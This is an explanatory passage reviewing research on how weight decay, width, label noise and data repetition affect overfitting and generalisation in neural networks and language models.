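Their experiments support this. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images, the test error of a residual network, a standard image classifier, depended mainly on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, and was lowest when that product was about 0.005. Runs with the same final training loss and weight norm also had different test errors, and the best of them had started with a large learning rate. This cannot happen in ridge regression, where each penalty has only one solution. In a network, many different sets of weights give the penalised objective the same value, so the objective doesn't determine the predictions.

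### Bias and variance in wider networks

In 1992, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat wrote that bias falls and variance rises as a neural network gains hidden units. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured both by training networks with one hidden layer on 50 resampled versions of each training set and comparing the predictions. They used no weight decay, dropout or augmentation, and generally kept training long after the networks had fitted every label.

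Bias and variance both fell as the networks got wider, even when they were trained on only 100 images of handwritten digits. In a regression on 80 noisy points from a sine curve, the fitted curves varied less from run to run for networks with 10,000 hidden units than for networks with 15.

Neal and colleagues also split the variance into a part due to the choice of training sample and a part due to the random starting weights. On two sets of photographs, the first part rose slowly with width and then levelled off, while the second shrank once the networks were overparameterised. The total fell because the second part shrank by more than the first grew.

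These networks had no explicit regulariser, but they still needed tuning. In the experiments with 100 training images, the researchers used separate validation data to choose a learning rate for each width. When they used the same learning rate for every width, bias no longer fell steadily as width increased.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, studied a wider range of networks. They trained residual networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10, varying the width from one-eighth to four times the standard size. As the width increased, bias fell throughout, but variance first rose and then fell. The same rise and fall in variance appeared with other networks, data sets and loss functions, and Yang and colleagues point out that it is also visible in some of the earlier plots by Neal and colleagues.

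The variance can come from a network's random weights, even when there is no noise to fit. Yang and colleagues analysed a two-layer linear network whose first layer forms p random combinations of d inputs and stays fixed. The responses have no noise, the data are unlimited, and the ridge penalty on the second layer is very small. If γ = p/d is below 1, the network can recover only the part of the true coefficients that lies in a random p-dimensional space. On average, this part equals γ times the true coefficients. As shares of the signal, the squared bias is therefore (1 − γ)² and the variance, which comes entirely from the random first layer, is γ(1 − γ). The variance peaks at p = d/2 and is zero at p = d.

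Yang and colleagues used weight decay in their main experiments, and conjecture that the variance eventually falls because of regularisation. Measurements by Neal and colleagues show that this regularisation need not be explicit, at least in networks with one hidden layer.

### Double descent needs noise to be visible

As a network widens, its bias falls, while its variance rises and then falls. Test error is the sum of the two, so its shape depends on their relative sizes. If bias is much larger, test error falls throughout. If the peak in variance is large enough, test error shows double descent, as in linear regression.

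Yang and colleagues usually saw the error fall steadily. When they replaced a share of the training labels with random ones, the variance grew and double descent appeared. They note that Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) also had to add label noise in some cases to produce double descent in modern networks. A network whose error falls steadily may therefore still have a variance peak that is too small to outweigh the falling bias.

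Width and depth also have different effects. Deeper residual networks had lower bias but higher variance. At the sizes tested, bias fell more than variance rose, so deeper networks generally predicted better, but very deep ones might not.

### Does more data remove the harm from noise?

Good test accuracy on clean labels does not show whether overfitting is benign or tempered. So in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) flipped a share of the training labels, trained on larger and larger samples, and plotted test error against the share flipped. As the sample grows, this curve should flatten towards the lowest achievable error at every noise level below one half if overfitting is benign, and keep its slope if it is tempered.

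When a large residual network was trained to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until it fitted every label, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels. This rise persisted as the training set grew, a pattern called tempered overfitting. A network of the same design, trained on handwritten digits, showed a benign pattern after a single pass through the data and a tempered one after training to exact fit. Fitting the noise exactly therefore caused a lasting increase in test error that early stopping, an explicit regulariser, avoided.

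The evidence from Mallinar and colleagues is limited because they had to infer the behaviour of infinite samples from finite ones. It is compatible with the theorems that prove benign overfitting. Many of those theorems let the number of input variables grow with the sample size, whereas photographs of a given size have the same number of pixels however many are in the sample.

Theorems for networks show a similar pattern. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves for a simple data distribution that overfitting changes gradually from tempered to benign as the input dimension increases. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that overfitting is tempered in deep networks whose weights take only two values, both for the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and for a typical one that does. It also cites Manoj and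 Srebro's proof that overfitting is tempered for the shortest computer program that reproduces a noisy data set. Choosing the simplest exact fit can therefore prevent catastrophic overfitting, although the noise still has an effect.

### Language models that see each text once

Most language models, by contrast, never fit their training data exactly. They learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and developers have usually trained them with about one pass over a very large body of text. Each batch is therefore new to the model, so the training loss approximates the error on new text. D'Angelo and colleagues confirmed that a small model trained this way had almost no gap between training and validation loss, even without weight decay.

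Developers use weight decay anyway, commonly at a strength of 0.1. D'Angelo and colleagues found that it lowers the training loss, which one would not expect a penalty on complexity to do. They attribute this to the size of each training step relative to the weights. A step of size η turns the weight vector by an angle roughly proportional to η/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the vector's length. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so each step changes the model more.

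To test this, they trained a model with 124 million parameters without weight decay, but adjusted the learning rate throughout so that η/‖w‖ matched that of a run with weight decay. The two loss curves coincided when the runs used high-precision arithmetic, but in the lower-precision format that developers normally use, the run without weight decay broke down partway through. In one-pass training, weight decay therefore mainly makes optimisation faster and more stable.

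### When the text has to be repeated

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation spent on pre-training grows fourfold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English languages, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as areas where text is already scarce. Developers can train on the same text several times, but the model can then start to memorise it.

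Kim and colleagues trained their models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, validation loss eventually rose with more passes over the data, and it also rose with more parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each. They then tuned weight decay as well.

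| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, loss fell steadily as the models grew, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The best weight decay for the two largest models was about 30 times the usual value. Kim and colleagues compare this with ridge regression theory, in which a well-chosen penalty removes the double-descent peak.

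Newer experiments also suggest that the usual weight decay is too weak for repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 257 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, had a validation loss of 3.88 with standard weight decay and 3.42 with much stronger weight decay. The second model gives the correct next token a probability about 58% higher, on a geometric average. Adding a training task that randomly hides some of the input tokens lowered the loss by up to another 0.03, which Xu and colleagues estimate has the same effect as about 30% more text.

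The benefit depends on how often the text repeats. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models and described their loss by the usual formula for fresh data plus a term for overfitting. In its simplest form this term is

P × R × N/U

where R is the number of passes after the first, N the number of parameters and U the number of different tokens. The constant P measures how badly a training method suffers from repetition. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, but it also increased the loss after a single pass. The stronger setting therefore pays off only once there is enough repetition.

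For 250 million tokens, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that the stronger setting would overtake the weaker one at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. They then trained models for each budget, using the size and number of passes given by their formula. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Arithmetic operations | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
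|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| 10 × 10¹⁸ | 23.1 | 20.3 |

With the usual weight decay, tripling the computation brought almost no improvement. With the stronger setting, the model kept improving.

### Substitutes for a stronger penalty

Besides weight decay, averaging several models can limit this overfitting. Kim and colleagues trained several models of 300 million parameters from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They estimate that the loss of such an ensemble approaches 3.34 as the number of models grows, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. Large ensembles worked best when each member was trained with less weight decay and more passes over the data than a model used alone, and these settings lowered the estimated loss to 3.27. As in a random forest, averaging cancels some of the error that each member makes by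 fitting its data too closely, so the members need less regularisation.

Batch size also affects validation loss. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each batch size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a best validation loss of 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512, a size closer to common practice. Smaller batches make training noisier, and Min suggests that this noise acts as implicit regularisation.

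At the best batch size, the weight decay that suited a single pass, 0.3, was still the best after 20 passes. Tuning weight decay mattered more for large batches, which have less noise. Regularisation could also substitute for the noise of small batches. When Min added weight decay on the part of the model that represents individual tokens, and regrouped the documents into new sequences on every pass, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128.

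Very small batches were worse again. With 16 sequences per batch, the 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually reached a lower training loss but a higher validation loss than with 64. The best models in these experiments therefore don't interpolate their training data. Their training stops while the training loss could still fall, and stopping early is a form of explicit regularisation.

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but they tested language models only in training runs of roughly one pass over the data. The later results show that strong weight decay reduces overfitting to repeated text, but they don't establish how. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so stronger weight decay also changed the relative size of the training steps. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and still needed strong weight decay,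 so a simple change of step size is unlikely to explain the benefit. A direct test would train on repeated text without weight decay while matching the relative step sizes, as in the one-pass experiment.

### How much the linear and kernel theorems explain

The theorems apply most directly to the very wide networks that behave like kernel regression. Li and colleagues explain that when gradient descent fits a kernel method, training time acts much like 1/λ in ridge regression. Stopping early is therefore similar to adding a penalty. As the kernel theory predicts, networks in the label-noise tests were benign when trained briefly and tempered when trained to exact fit.

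Label noise also affects how much explicit regularisation helps, roughly as it does in linear regression. The labels in CIFAR-10 are almost noise-free, and weight decay changed accuracy there by less than two points. In language modelling, the next word is often uncertain even to a perfect predictor, and the right weight decay made a large difference once the training text repeated. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because augmentation also adds information about which changes to an image preserve its label.

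The theorems are less informative about where good features come from. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a minimum-norm kernel method and had a test error of 1.2%. First transforming the images with wavelets, which pick out local edges and textures, halved the error to 0.6%. It also raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390, so the smaller norm did not indicate the better predictor. An explicit penalty improved neither version, so the choice of features mattered more than the penalty.

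A network, unlike a fixed kernel, can learn such features from the data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit, and that their internal features adapt to the task during training. In that case, the effective ranks and eigenvalues that determine whether exact fit is benign depend on the training, so an analyst cannot calculate them beforehand from the inputs and the network's design.
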